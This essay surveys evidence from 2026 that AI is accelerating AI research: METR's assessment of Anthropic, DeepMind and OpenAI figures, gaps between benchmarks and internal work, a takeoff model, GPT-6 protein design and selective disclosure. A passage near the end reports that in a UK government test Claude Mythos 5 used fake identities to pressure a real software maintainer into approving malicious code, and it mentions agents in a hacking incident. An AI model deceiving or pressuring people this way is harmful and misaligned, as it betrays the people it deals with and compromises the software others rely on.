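Companies that use AI to develop AI are the largest self-improvement loops, though people still run much of the process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at such a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

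METR's estimate rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

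All of this evidence comes from well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work. The assessment shows fast progress where results are easy to check, but it can't show that progress is slower elsewhere because it has no comparable measure for tasks without clear answers.

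Google DeepMind's figures for October 2026 suggest less change than Anthropic's. Decrypt reported that the company had seen no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, and the company's own capability index had risen at a steady rate. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The contrast with Anthropic may be partly due to the companies' different measures.

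People still do much of the checking. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Employees chose the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. If the agents produce more experiments than people have time to assess, people's time becomes the main limit on verification.

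Models appear to handle much longer tasks on benchmarks than in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. The length inferred from benchmarks is 33 times the length OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. Internal tasks may be vaguer or depend more on knowledge of the company's systems, so checking may not explain all of the gap.

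A simple model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) illustrates how much hard-to-check work could affect the overall pace of AI progress. It separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a larger training run can test. The second is deciding whether the measured result reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to test. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If AI improves at the second only one-sixth as fast as at the first, the date moves to February 2029. The one-sixth ratio is an assumption, so the 20-month delay is illustrative.

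### Laboratory tests and live systems

Physical experiments can answer questions that no program can, but they take far longer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins. Laboratory tests found evidence that some designs attached to each of five target molecules. UA.News, summarizing a report in *Nature*, put the success rate at about 11%, so a laboratory would need to make and test about nine designs, on average, to find one that works.

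Specialized biology models helped supply the protein sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% does not measure GPT-6 alone. These models served partly as a cheap first check before the laboratory tests. It is also hard to tell whether the figure shows progress. In 2023, Watson, Juergens and colleagues reported a 19% success rate for RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, but the targets and the standard for success may not be comparable. Attaching to a target is only the first requirement for a useful drug, and later tests take years.

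Agents that act on live systems can do harm. Bot Mutiny reports that during a UK government test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. METR has also investigated the behavior of agents in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Other explanations for the pattern

AI has improved faster at writing proofs and programs than at research judgement and, as far as anyone can tell, than at laboratory biology. One possible reason is that proofs and programs are inexpensive to check. Another is that models have more training data for them, since the internet contains enormous amounts of code and worked mathematics, and models can also learn from Mathlib, a large library of verified proofs. Very little text records how an experienced researcher chooses between two projects, and even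 less records how the rejected project would have turned out.

AI companies have also spent heavily on coding and maths, partly because reinforcement learning works well there, and it works well because programs can check the answers cheaply. Some of the effect of this investment is therefore an indirect effect of cheap checks. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that some of Anthropic's recent acceleration happened because progress became easier to make, for instance through reinforcement learning, and not because more research effort went into it. If so, cheap checks also contributed indirectly to that acceleration.

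Selective disclosure is harder to correct for. Companies announce the conjectures their models prove but seldom list the ones they fail to prove, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check whether that evidence also came mainly from tasks with clear answers.

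Success is also easier to notice where it is easy to check. The Lean community confirmed the Riemann proof in one day. If an agent had proposed an equally valuable direction for alignment research that day, confirming its value might have taken years. A list of AI's greatest achievements would therefore favor mathematics even if progress were equal in every field. Hand-graded tests such as Epoch's avoid part of this problem because the graders examine every attempt, including failures. Repeating the same tests with new models, and with graders who don't know which model did the work, would show whether hard-to-check skills are improving more slowly.
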